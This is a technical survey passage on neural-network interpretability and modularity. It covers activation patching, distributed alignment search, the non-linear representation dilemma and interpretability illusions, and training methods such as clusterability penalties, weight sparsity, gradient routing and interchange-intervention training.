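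A practical reason to treat linear maps differently from nonlinear ones is that the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so a single neuron there can read any direction that a linear map isolates. A nonlinear map may instead compute something that the network has not yet computed.

Many interpretability methods assume that information has this linear form. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, state the linear representation hypothesis as

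a = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ,

where each c is the vector for one concept present in the input. They point out that a plain sum of this kind can't distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. Their remedy is to combine a vector for each item with a vector for its position, by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other, and to add up the results. As long as the position vectors are linearly independent, a linear operation can recover the item in any position.

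Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula, followed by a linear map, to small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers. When they replaced the networks' own encodings with the fitted ones, the outputs were still right 99.97% of the time on average. If such a sum were exact and the positions' subspaces didn't overlap, a linear map could give every position its own module, since any number can appear in any position. The formula fitted the internal activations of large language models less closely, accounting for over 60% of the variance.

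### Swapping variables in language models

The way Besserve and colleagues made hybrids from two faces closely resembles a technique in language-model research called the interchange intervention, or activation patching. A researcher runs a model on a base input, replaces some hidden values with those from a source input, and lets the model finish. Besserve and colleagues ask whether the result is a valid picture, while interpretability researchers usually apply a stricter test and require the output to change exactly as a proposed algorithm predicts.

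In one task, a network receives two pairs of items and must output "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. One proposed algorithm computes "left pair equal" and "right pair equal" separately, then compares the two answers. Suppose that in the base input the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the output is "false". In the source input, the left pair doesn't match. If the network contains a variable for "left pair equal", copying its value from source to base should make both answers "no" and the output "true".

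The variable may not correspond to particular neurons, so Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search in 2023 to find its subspace. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the swap as

new a = Q⁻¹((I − D)Q a_base + D Q a_source),

where I is the matrix that changes nothing and D keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero. In words, Q changes the coordinates, the swap replaces one block, and Q⁻¹ changes them back. The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts Q to make the model's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new swaps for which they do match.

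This procedure tests a more specific claim than Saha and colleagues' ablations do, because a swap has to produce a particular answer, whereas an ablation only has to make performance worse. But the search can also mislead in another way, because it trains Q directly on the effects of interventions.

### Any algorithm in almost any network

Nothing in the general definition of a match between network and algorithm requires Q to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some such limit the definition says almost nothing. Under five assumptions, an invertible map exists that matches any network perfectly to any algorithm for its task:

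- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one hidden state that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order of layers, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that copy values from other runs, such as interchange interventions. Roughly, it holds because every hidden state identifies its input, so an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table that assigns each state whatever values the algorithm needs. Swapping values between two inputs often gives a combination that no real input has, and the inverse map can send this combination to any hidden state that leads to the required output.

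Allowing any transformation would also make Besserve and colleagues' definition trivial. They assume that the latent inputs combine freely and that the picture determines them, so the hidden variables must determine them too. A map that undoes the first half of the generator therefore turns the hidden variables back into the latent inputs. Because these combine freely, every generator has modules in the new coordinates, and disentangled inputs guarantee modules that each change one property. Since the map does the unmixing, the distinction between disentangled inputs and modular hidden layers disappears.

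Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps in practice, using reversible neural networks as the nonlinear maps. They tested a small three-layer network that was almost always right on the matching-pairs task. The algorithm that computes both equalities matched the early layers better than the third under linear maps, but matched every layer almost perfectly under nonlinear ones. The nonlinear results therefore didn't show where the network holds the equalities. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights.

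Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a language task. Each sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John, then names John again and stops just before saying who receives something from him. The correct next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learn the task, but nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. In the largest model, a map with eight layers scored nearly 100% throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only when that model was fully trained.

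None of these maps got much above 50% for an algorithm that copies the first item and computes everything else in one step. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps being too small. More importantly, the language maps scored poorly on test sentences with names that were absent from their training. A lookup table would fail in the same way, so testing on new material can expose at least some false matches.

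Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map may miss variables that a network uses, while an unrestricted one can find variables that aren't there, and they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. They suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the features of interest are linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the language model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps had partly learned the task.

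Subspaces under linear maps are therefore the best place to look for modules at present, provided the map works on new inputs and fails on shuffled labels and untrained networks. Single neurons are still more convenient for editing a network where they suffice, because they don't require learning a map first.

### Right answers by the wrong route

Even a linear subspace can produce the predicted output in a misleading way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero.

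If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, copying the third neuron's value from the source gives the hidden values (1, 0, 5) and the output 5, as expected. Copying the value along the direction that points equally towards the first two neurons instead gives the hidden values (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. Makelov and colleagues call this an illusion. The first neuron varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The patch uses the difference in that neuron's value between the two inputs to activate the second neuron, which is normally inactive.

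They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search to find a single direction for the order of the names, first among the 3,072 neurons inside one layer and then in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. At least three quarters of the dimensions inside the layer have no effect on its output, so illusions can easily arise there.

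Copying the value along the direction inside the layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When Makelov and colleagues kept only the part of the direction that can affect the layer's output, the reduction was 13.5%. Copying all of the layer's neurons slightly strengthened the preference. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Copying the value along it reduced the preference by 140.7%, reversing the preference on average, and by 127.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the relevant later components ignore.

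In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They apply the check to the third neuron of the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the true carrier of x. They calculate that keeping only the part of its direction that affects the output gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the true carrier as well. The 1.8 depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. If the patch replaces the full value along that line, the output is 5 for both the third neuron and the supposedly illusory direction. Either way, the check can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in so small a network.

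Besserve and colleagues' product test gives a different result for the example. In normal use the first and third neurons are always equal and the second is zero, so neither (1, 0, 5) nor (3, 2, 1) ever occurs. The third neuron isn't a module by itself, because the first always has the same value. Makelov and colleagues also note that rotating the hidden layer can give the misleading direction the role of the faithful one. They argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix components that are really separate, so the distinction between the two directions is less arbitrary there.

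Wu and colleagues object to the GPT-2 evidence partly because they judge success differently. The direction inside the layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Their own search gave about 4% inside the layer and 70% in the residual stream, close to the original results. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components may each contribute part of a signal, so a component that shifts the model's preference by nearly half matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

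Wu and colleagues' reply is stronger on a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues made a larger model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to reproduce the source's answer, and would probably fail on other facts. Both groups still agree on the main practical result, that the order of the names is easy to change in the residual stream and hard to change inside that layer.

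### Activations outside their natural range

Grant and colleagues examined more generally whether interventions create hidden states that the network never produces by itself. Suppose that the natural states fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) are then both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre.

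They prove that enough swaps of single coordinates must leave the natural range unless that range is a box whose sides line up with the axes. Such a box is a Cartesian product of intervals, which is a special case of the product condition for modules. A swap that leaves the natural range is therefore direct evidence that the swapped coordinates aren't modules in the strict sense, even if the output looks right.

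Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods in trained models: adding the average difference between two classes to the activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and using a version of distributed alignment search that learns the size of the subspace. All three moved activations measurably away from their natural distribution.

Some of these departures are harmless because later layers ignore the direction in which the state has moved, or respond only to whether a value is positive, so the output is the same as for a natural state. Others can mislead. Grant and colleagues show this with a small ReLU network that assigns inputs to class A when the sum of three neurons is positive. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B input changed the answer to A. For one of the two kinds of B input, the change came entirely from a neuron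 that is inactive for every natural input. The experimenter would see the expected answer but learn nothing about how the network normally recognises class A.

An unnatural state can also cause trouble later. In an extended version of the network, the same patch still gives the answer A at most settings of a context signal. At 0.8, however, it gives C, although the signal must exceed 1 to produce C naturally. Tests at only the lower settings would miss this problem.

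To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to distributed alignment search. For each swap, they average natural hidden states that already have the variable values the swap should produce, and call the result b. The penalty is

½‖new a − b‖² − ½ cos(new a, b),

where the first term measures distance and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty brought the swapped states closer to natural ones without lowering the accuracy of the swaps.

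A modified penalty, applied only to the subspaces that matter for the output, also helped in an artificial task with ten classes, reducing the average departure from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. Maps learned on some classes and tested on others did better when trained with the penalty than when trained only on outputs.

Grant and colleagues tested the modified penalty only in simple settings, and they warn that silent neurons may still become active even when the departure is smaller. They recommend testing interventions in different contexts and reporting how far they move the activations. The penalty also requires natural examples of the combination that a swap is supposed to create. If the data contain only some combinations of hair colour and pose, there are no examples to average for the others.

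## Can a changed training objective make hidden layers modular?

The searches for subspaces start from a finished network. A researcher can instead decide where the modules should be before training, and change the training so that they form there. The objective can depend on the weights, the hidden values or the results of interventions, as well as the outputs. The spectral-independence penalty and the low-rank penalties in the bump task were narrow examples. Five broader methods make hidden layers more orderly in networks ranging from digit classifiers to language models. Most of the tests remove a part of the network and measure the damage, which is easier than showing that the part can be changed freely.

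### Penalising connections between groups

The most direct approach is to divide each layer's neurons into groups and penalise the weights that connect one group to another. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, define the clusterability of a weight matrix W as

C = (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over pairs in the same group) / (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over all pairs),

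where Wᵢⱼ connects neuron i in one layer to neuron j in the next. Training then minimises the usual loss minus a multiple of C. With k equal groups, random weights score about 1/k. The first layer of the mixed toy network has the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, so with one neuron per group it scores 2/4, no better than chance. The modular version scores 1.

A high score for one matrix doesn't rule out mixing in an earlier layer. Suppose the mixed toy network had an extra layer that copied u and v. That layer's weights would score a perfect 1, but u and v would still each depend on both hair and pose. Penalising every matrix would prevent such mixing if the inputs were disentangled, but it can't in a network that receives photographs or words, because information about every factor may reach every group from the start.

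Ordinary training produced little clusterability. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best division into two groups that a clustering algorithm found scored about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. Golechha and colleagues then trained networks with the penalty, using four arbitrary groups of equal size. A small transformer learned modular addition completely while every component became fully clusterable. An earlier paper, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), also reported making fully connected networks more clusterable with little loss of accuracy.

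To find out what the groups did, Golechha and colleagues switched off one group at a time, then left on only one at a time. In the CIFAR-10 network, one group was both necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising trucks, but arbitrary groups in an ordinary network also specialised in classes. They also trained Gemma, a language model, further on chemistry questions. Its groups hardly specialised in any topic, with or without the penalty, and the penalised model performed worse. A penalised GPT-2 with only one group left on in a layer got 80% of its predictions wrong, far more than an ordinary GPT-2 in the same test.

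The penalty made the network easier to separate into parts. For each CIFAR-10 class, the researchers kept removing connections as long as the network could still recognise the class, then counted the remaining weights. Networks trained without the penalty needed 61.25% more weights on average. The penalty applied to only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 weights, so deleting those connections can't by itself explain the difference, and training must have reorganised the rest of the network as well.

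Other penalties encourage neurons to form groups without specifying which neurons belong together. In networks that learn by trial and error, *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) gives neurons positions in space and penalises long connections, a method borrowed from models of the brain. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) found in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* that dropout, a standard technique that sets random neurons to zero during training, increased modularity dramatically, while penalties on the weights had more modest effects.

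They also found that grouping neurons by the inputs that affect them gave quite different results from grouping them by their effects on the output. A penalty that produces one kind of group may therefore do little to produce the other. Someone editing a face generator needs neurons grouped by their effects on the output, because an edit acts through those effects.

### Holding nearly all weights at zero

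Training can also limit connections throughout a network, without choosing groups in advance. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily share a concept with hundreds of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually lowered the number of nonzero weights allowed, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations nonzero.

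The researchers compared the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To isolate the circuit for a task, they gave every neuron and channel an on–off switch. They then trained the switches, with the weights fixed, to keep the task loss low while leaving as few parts on as possible. A part that was off was held at its average value over the training data. The size of a circuit is the number of nonzero weights that connect its remaining parts.

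At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The circuits were sufficient, since the model could still do the task with everything outside them frozen at its average value. They were also necessary, because freezing only the circuits severely damaged performance.

Some circuits were small enough to explain in full. The one for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a string has opened, another records which kind of mark opened it, and an attention head carries the second neuron's value to the end of the string. Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from this that a very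 long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

A small circuit can still be connected to the rest of the network. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses only 9. Changing one of these components could therefore affect other behaviour through the remaining 32. Only some parts of the circuit had the same meaning throughout the training data. In the more complex circuits, concepts were often still spread over several parts that also did other jobs.

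Freezing parts at their averages is also a limited test of modularity. If a neuron is always either 0 or 1, its average may be a value it never takes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of ablation is an imperfect measure of whether a circuit describes the model's real computation. For the three circuits they studied by hand, they also checked their descriptions by copying activations between runs. These checks show what the parts do in a given task, but not that the parts can take new values without disturbing anything else.

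With the number of nonzero weights held constant, wider models predicted code better and had smaller circuits. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) reports a similar benefit in small networks, where adding neurons without adding nonzero weights reduced interference between features. But Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so the team doesn't expect them ever to match the most capable models.

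For that reason they also tried to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model together with maps, called bridges, that convert between its activations and those of an already trained ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and passed the change through a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar edit, meant to make the model end a line with a colon instead of starting a new line, worked less well. The bridges can therefore locate a useful direction in an ordinary model, but they don't reorganise its hidden layers.

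### Making groups compete for inputs

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) divides a layer into groups and places no penalty on the weights. It measures how strongly each group responds to an input by the overall size of the group's activations. A standard formula turns these strengths into shares q that add up to one. The layer then keeps the strongest group and sets the others to zero.

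The training loss has two extra terms,

(average of H(q) over the inputs) − H(average of q over the inputs),

where H is the entropy, which is zero when one group has the whole share and highest when all the shares are equal. Minimising the first term makes each input favour one group. The second term encourages different inputs to favour different groups. With four groups, perfect specialisation gives 0 − ln 4, or about −1.39. If every input favours the same group, both entropies are zero and so is the total. If every input divides its share equally, the total is ln 4 − ln 4, which is also zero. Only a clear choice for each input combined with balanced use of the groups lowers the loss. Neither term uses class labels.

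On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a small convolutional network with four competing groups of neurons was 57.8% accurate, compared with 58.8% after ordinary training. The mutual information between the class and the strongest group rose from 0.04 to 0.65, out of a possible 1.39. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance. In the version that gave these results, the groups also competed for neurons, so their sizes could change during training.

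A network trained with the clusterability penalty scored 57.7%, almost the same as Rossigneux and Haroun's own network, so their figures don't support their claim that the penalty damages accuracy. The two networks differed more clearly in specialisation, since the one trained with the penalty had a mutual information of only 0.05.

Dense training used the two extra terms but kept all the groups active. The groups still came to favour different classes, but they relied on one another, and the network did poorly when the researchers kept only the strongest group at test time. Sparse training, in which only one group was active from the start, produced groups that worked alone.

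Groups trained to work one at a time may be less accurate when they are all active. A sparsely trained network with competition in one layer was right 58.1% of the time with one group active and 53.5% with all four active. With competition in two layers, activating all the groups reduced accuracy from 59.4% to 36.2%. The later layers had learned to handle the output of one group at a time, so activity in the other groups interfered.

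Rossigneux and Haroun also removed each group and compared the loss of accuracy on the classes that mostly used it with the loss on all the others. In the third fully connected layer, with competition, accuracy fell by 27.3 percentage points on the classes that mostly used the group and 9.2 on the others, a gap of 18.2. The gap for arbitrary groups in an ordinary network was 6.8. In the second layer, the gap was 11.0 with competition and 10.6 without it. Competition therefore had a strong effect on the causal organisation of the third layer and almost none on that of the second, although it made the strongest group far more informative about the class in both.

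### Choosing which data train which part

If a researcher already knows what a part of the network should do, they can control which examples train it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) leaves the network's ordinary computation unchanged and modifies the gradients, which pass backwards from the output and determine how each weight changes. For each kind of example, the method multiplies the gradients at chosen places by a mask. A zero in the mask blocks the gradient, so that example can't train the weights behind it.

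Their simplest network compresses a picture of a handwritten digit into a code of 32 numbers and then rebuilds the picture. Pictures of 0 to 4 trained only the first half of the code, and pictures of 5 to 9 only the second half. The objective also penalised large code values. Cloud and colleagues then trained a new decoder to rebuild all the digits from the second half alone. It could rebuild 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. The penalty matters because an encoder trained on only one set of digits normally produces a code from which a decoder can also rebuild the other set.

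Cloud and colleagues restricted training on the word "California" in a language model with 303 million parameters so that it affected only one number in the residual stream across 13 layers. Adding to that number made the model write about California. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with the number, although the researchers had not restricted training on them. They call this spread absorption. They suggest that once a region has learned something useful, it reduces the errors on related examples, which makes other regions less likely to learn the same thing.

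Absorption is most useful when labels are incomplete. The researchers trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove what it had learned from stories that mentioned forests or trees. They added extra neurons, routed the training updates from selected words in these stories to those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. When only some of the stories had labels, gradient routing removed more of the ability than training a new model without the labelled stories. When all of them had labels, leaving the stories out held up better against later retraining. Gradient routing also made the model worse on the other stories, and routing more data did more damage.

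A larger test shows that the separation can be incomplete. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues directed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on a virology data set and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the rest of the model also relied heavily on them. A short period of further training on web text repaired most of the general damage. After the researchers retrained the model on two virology examples, its loss was still 0.18 above the original on virology but only 0.03 above it on web text. The model had selectively lost some virology knowledge, but this required further training as well as deleting the neurons.

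They also used the method when only a few of an agent's outcomes were labelled. An agent in a small grid could walk to a diamond or a ghost, and the researchers usually couldn't observe which it had reached. They directed the updates from the observed cases to one of two subnetworks, depending on the outcome. When the agent then used only the diamond subnetwork, it headed towards diamonds, even in unobserved cases. With 5% of outcomes observed, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many observed outcomes. But the network was designed with two subnetworks, so the architecture provided part of the separation.

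### Training on the swaps themselves

Interchange interventions, which copy hidden values from one run to another, can be used to train a network as well as to analyze it. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) start with a causal model of the task and assign each of its variables to particular neurons. During training, they copy the values of one variable's neurons from a source input's run to a base input's run, and make the same swap in the causal model. The loss is the difference between the network's output and the causal model's output after the swap. If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the network is guaranteed to respond to these swaps as the causal model does.

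Their smallest example is a network that computes "and" for two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its hidden neurons have the values

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂,

and it answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1. It is right for all four inputs. In the causal model, one variable stores x₁ and the other x₂. Take the base (1, 1) and the source (1, 0). Both have x₁ = 1, so copying h₁ should leave the answer "true". But h₁ falls from 0.5 to 0.45, the sum falls to exactly 1, and the answer becomes "false". Of the 32 possible swaps, 6 fail in this way.

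One training step on one of the six failed swaps corrects all six. It raises the two main weights to about 0.50 and 0.55, lowers the threshold and slightly increases the output weights. The two small weights of 0.05 don't change, so each hidden neuron still depends on both inputs. For the same base and source, the hybrid now has the hidden values 0.50 and 0.60, a pair that no input produces, but the answer is correct. Swap training has corrected the outputs without removing the mixing, so neither neuron passes Besserve and colleagues' product test.

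A larger experiment used pictures of four handwritten digits in a grid. The digit at the top left determined which of the other three was the answer. Certain digits never appeared in certain positions during training, such as 1, 2 or 3 at the top right. An ordinary network got 99.1% of the training pictures right but none of the test pictures, which contained those missing combinations. Geiger and colleagues assigned each digit to the matching quarter of an early layer and trained on swaps, which raised test accuracy to 93.9%. The swaps had the predicted effect in 94.9% of test cases, up from 20.6%.

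Most of that improvement came from exposure to new combinations. The researchers had also copied hidden values from one quarter to another, so the network could be trained on the hidden pattern for a 2 at the top right without being shown such a picture. When they swapped values only between matching quarters, test accuracy was 0.1%. Moving the digits around in the training pictures, with no change inside the network, gave an accuracy of 90.9%. Swapping the hidden values added only three percentage points.

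A language task separates the two effects more clearly. A pretrained model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Adding recombined sentences to the training data made its answers perfect, but swapping the hidden variable meant to compare the two sentences' verb phrases rarely had the right effect. Swap training made both the answers and the swaps nearly perfect, provided the variable was in the middle layers or later. This is good evidence that an internal objective can produce structure that better training data does not, even when that data makes the outputs correct.

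Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that training with this method never swaps neurons that have no assigned variable, so these neurons may also carry out part of the computation. Their stricter version swaps those neurons too and penalises any change in the output. They trained the main set of 16 small transformers until every swap in the validation data had the right effect, including swaps that should change nothing. In comparable networks trained by the original method, some neurons outside the intended circuit still had large effects.

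Users of the method must specify the algorithm beforehand. This was no obstacle for Gupta and colleagues, who wanted networks with known circuits for testing interpretability tools, but it is a greater difficulty in practical use. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which trains a network to forecast blood sugar in people with diabetes, notes that different assignments of variables to neurons can give different results. *CAuSE* (2025) uses the method to explain an existing classifier, which can itself provide the target for each swap.

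### What each method requires

| Method | What the researcher must specify | Main test inside the network | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusterability penalty | The groups of neurons | Switching groups on and off | Worse performance in Gemma, little in smaller tasks |
| Weight sparsity | The share of nonzero weights | Freezing parts at their averages | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
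| Competition | The layer and the number of groups | Removing groups | About one point of accuracy on ImageNet-100 |
| Gradient routing | Labels for some data, and a region for each label | Removing regions | Worse performance on the data to be kept |
| Interchange training | A causal model, and the neurons for each variable | Swapping values between inputs | Two runs per swap, but no loss of accuracy in the digit task |

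The methods that need the least information also give the least control over what each part will do. A researcher can choose to have four competing groups without knowing anything about the classes, but must find out after training what each group does, such as whether one handles dogs. Interchange training can put a chosen variable in a chosen place, but only if someone already knows how to compute the right answer after every swap. Gradient routing is a useful compromise because it needs only partial labels, which are much easier to obtain than a complete algorithm.

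*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), calls a method intrinsically interpretable if changing its interpretable parts directly alters the output. All five methods can produce parts that meet this condition. The condition for a module is stricter, because any of the module's usual values must be able to occur alongside any values of the rest of the layer.

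Competition fails the stricter condition by design because two groups are never active together, much like Johnston and Fusi's context groups. The two halves of the digit code also fail it, because no picture is both a 3 and a 7. These methods create separate parts for alternatives, such as dogs and vehicles, rather than for properties that every face has at once, such as hair colour and pose. Clusterability and weight sparsity could in principle separate such properties, but neither objective includes a term for whether the properties' values combine freely.

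Interchange training comes closest to making hidden layers modular because it trains directly on hybrids. It can make every swap produce a valid and correct output even when the hidden values could never occur together, as in the "and" network. That may be enough for someone who only wants to edit the output. But this applies only to the swaps that the causal model describes, and later layers may respond unpredictably to other unnatural states. Grant and colleagues designed their penalty on unnatural activations for maps that analyse a finished network, but a similar term could be added when training the network itself.

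Interchange training would be harder to apply to a face generator, because there is no correct picture of one person's face with another's hair to use as a target. One option is to score the realism of the hybrids with a diffusion model, as Jung and colleagues did for mixed latent inputs. This would reward valid outputs directly, but the objective would need a second term to ensure that each group has an effect, since swapping a group that does nothing always gives a realistic picture.

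## Does a modular architecture yield modular function?

A designer can also build a network from separate parts instead of training an undivided one to separate. Structural modularity is the degree to which a network's connections lie within its parts rather than between them. Functional modularity is the degree to which the parts do different jobs. A designer can impose structural modularity directly, but editing or repairing a network requires functional modularity. In the bump task, giving each input its own image-sized embedding kept the two coordinates apart only when Liang and colleagues also added penalties to the objective. In other experiments, limiting the connections between parts encouraged them to specialise, but often only when there were very few connections between them or each part was too small to do the whole task.

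### Latent inputs that enter at different depths

Leeb, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2020) tried to obtain disentangled latent inputs from the architecture alone in *Structure by Architecture*. Their structural autoencoder has an ordinary encoder, which turns a picture into a code of, say, 12 numbers. An ordinary decoder would receive all 12 at its first layer, but theirs splits them into segments that enter at different depths. In the most finely divided version, SAE-12, each number has its own entry point, where a small network turns it into a scale and a bias for every channel. The decoder multiplies each channel's activation map by its scale and adds its bias.

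A latent number that enters early passes through many nonlinear layers, while one that enters late can make only simple changes. On 3D Shapes, a dataset of computer-generated pictures of an object in a room, the early numbers came to control properties such as shape and viewpoint, and the late ones colours. The design imitates a structural causal model, with the latent numbers as the random noise in each variable's equation. Leeb and colleagues acknowledge that without labels the learned causal model may not match the true one.

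The objective measures only reconstruction, with no KL term, so there is no simple distribution from which to draw new codes. Leeb and colleagues solve this with hybrid sampling. They store the codes of 128 training pictures and build a new code by taking each number from a randomly chosen stored code, which allows 128¹², or about 2 × 10²⁵, combinations. If a segment contains several numbers, they copy the whole segment. The method adapts the hybrids of Besserve and colleagues to recombine latent inputs instead of hidden channels. It works well only if values from different codes can be combined freely.

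Hybrid sampling works with any autoencoder. Even variational autoencoders usually produced better images with it than by sampling from the Gaussian distributions they were trained to match. The structural autoencoders generally produced the best samples, except on CelebA, where a comparison network called AdaAE did better.

AdaAE also provides the clearest test of the architecture. AdaAE-12 is identical to SAE-12, except that every entry point receives all 12 numbers. On 3D Shapes, SAE-12 scored 0.999 on the DCI measure of disentanglement and AdaAE-12 scored 0.272. A plain autoencoder scored 0.326 and a variational one 0.441. Larger segments lowered the SAE score, to 0.815 with two numbers per segment and 0.577 with six.

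Locatello and colleagues' theorem suggests why separate entry points help. AdaAE's small networks can undo any rotation of the 12 numbers, so a mixed code works as well as an unmixed one. A small network that receives only one number can't undo a rotation, so an architecture with separate entry points supplies the built-in preference that disentanglement without labels requires.

The advantage did not extend to new shapes. Leeb and colleagues trained several kinds of autoencoder on 3D Shapes without any balls, then tested them on pictures of balls. The models tended to reconstruct a ball as a familiar shape, such as a cylinder. The researchers then retrained only the encoder or only the decoder on the full data set. For SAE-12, the average squared error on new pictures, multiplied by 1,000, was 13.2 before retraining, 7.7 after retraining the encoder and 0.42 after retraining the decoder.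 The plain autoencoder's errors were slightly lower (11.8, 7.3 and 0.38). The main obstacle was evidently that the decoders couldn't produce a ball, and the structural decoder was no better at this than an ordinary one.

These tests mostly concern the latent variables. The architecture does prevent a hidden layer from depending on numbers that enter after it. But each scale and bias acts on all the channels, so after the last entry point every channel can depend on all 12 numbers. A decoder could therefore score 0.999 even if none of its channels depended on shape alone.

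### Two networks joined by a few links

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, varied structural modularity directly. They joined two recurrent sub-networks of 100 neurons each and gave each one an image of a different handwritten digit. The whole network had to report one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other if not. The task seems ideal for a division of labour, because each sub-network can recognise its own digit and needs only one bit from the other sub-network to know whether the other digit is odd.

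Every neuron connects to all the others in its own sub-network, but only a fraction p of the 10,000 possible links in each direction exist between the two. A standard measure of structural modularity then equals

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which is 0 when every link exists and approaches 0.5 as the number of links falls to zero. Removing eight ninths of the links gives a Q of 0.4. By two of Béna and Goodman's three measures, however, specialisation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, which means fewer than about 100 links in each direction. By the third measure, it rose substantially from a Q of about 0.4.

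Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, repeated the test with 25 neurons in each sub-network. For their main measure, they trained a new classifier to recognise each digit from one sub-network's activations. A sub-network scores 1 if the classifier always recognises that sub-network's own digit and can only guess the other, and 0 if it recognises both equally well. They also measured how much worse a newly trained readout became at recognising each digit when they silenced one sub-network, and compared activations across pairs of inputs that share a digit. All three measures showed only weak specialisation, even with Q above 0.4.

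A low score means only that information about the other digit has also reached a sub-network, which may still do its own job well. The measures also show what information each part has better than they show what it contributes to the original task, because even the silencing test depends on a new readout.

Limited resources made specialisation more likely, but which limit mattered depended on the inputs each sub-network received. When each received only its own digit, the number of links between them determined whether they specialised. When both received both digits, what mattered was their size, and they specialised once they were too small to recognise two digits. Specialisation disappeared if the two digits were strongly correlated, because recognising one was then mostly enough to identify the other.

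The sub-networks also specialised more when they shared an output layer than when each had its own. With separate outputs, the more confident sub-network determined the answer. Often one sub-network came to determine every answer, so it needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman note that this is arguably also a division of labour, with one sub-network choosing the answer and the other supplying information, though their measures don't detect it.

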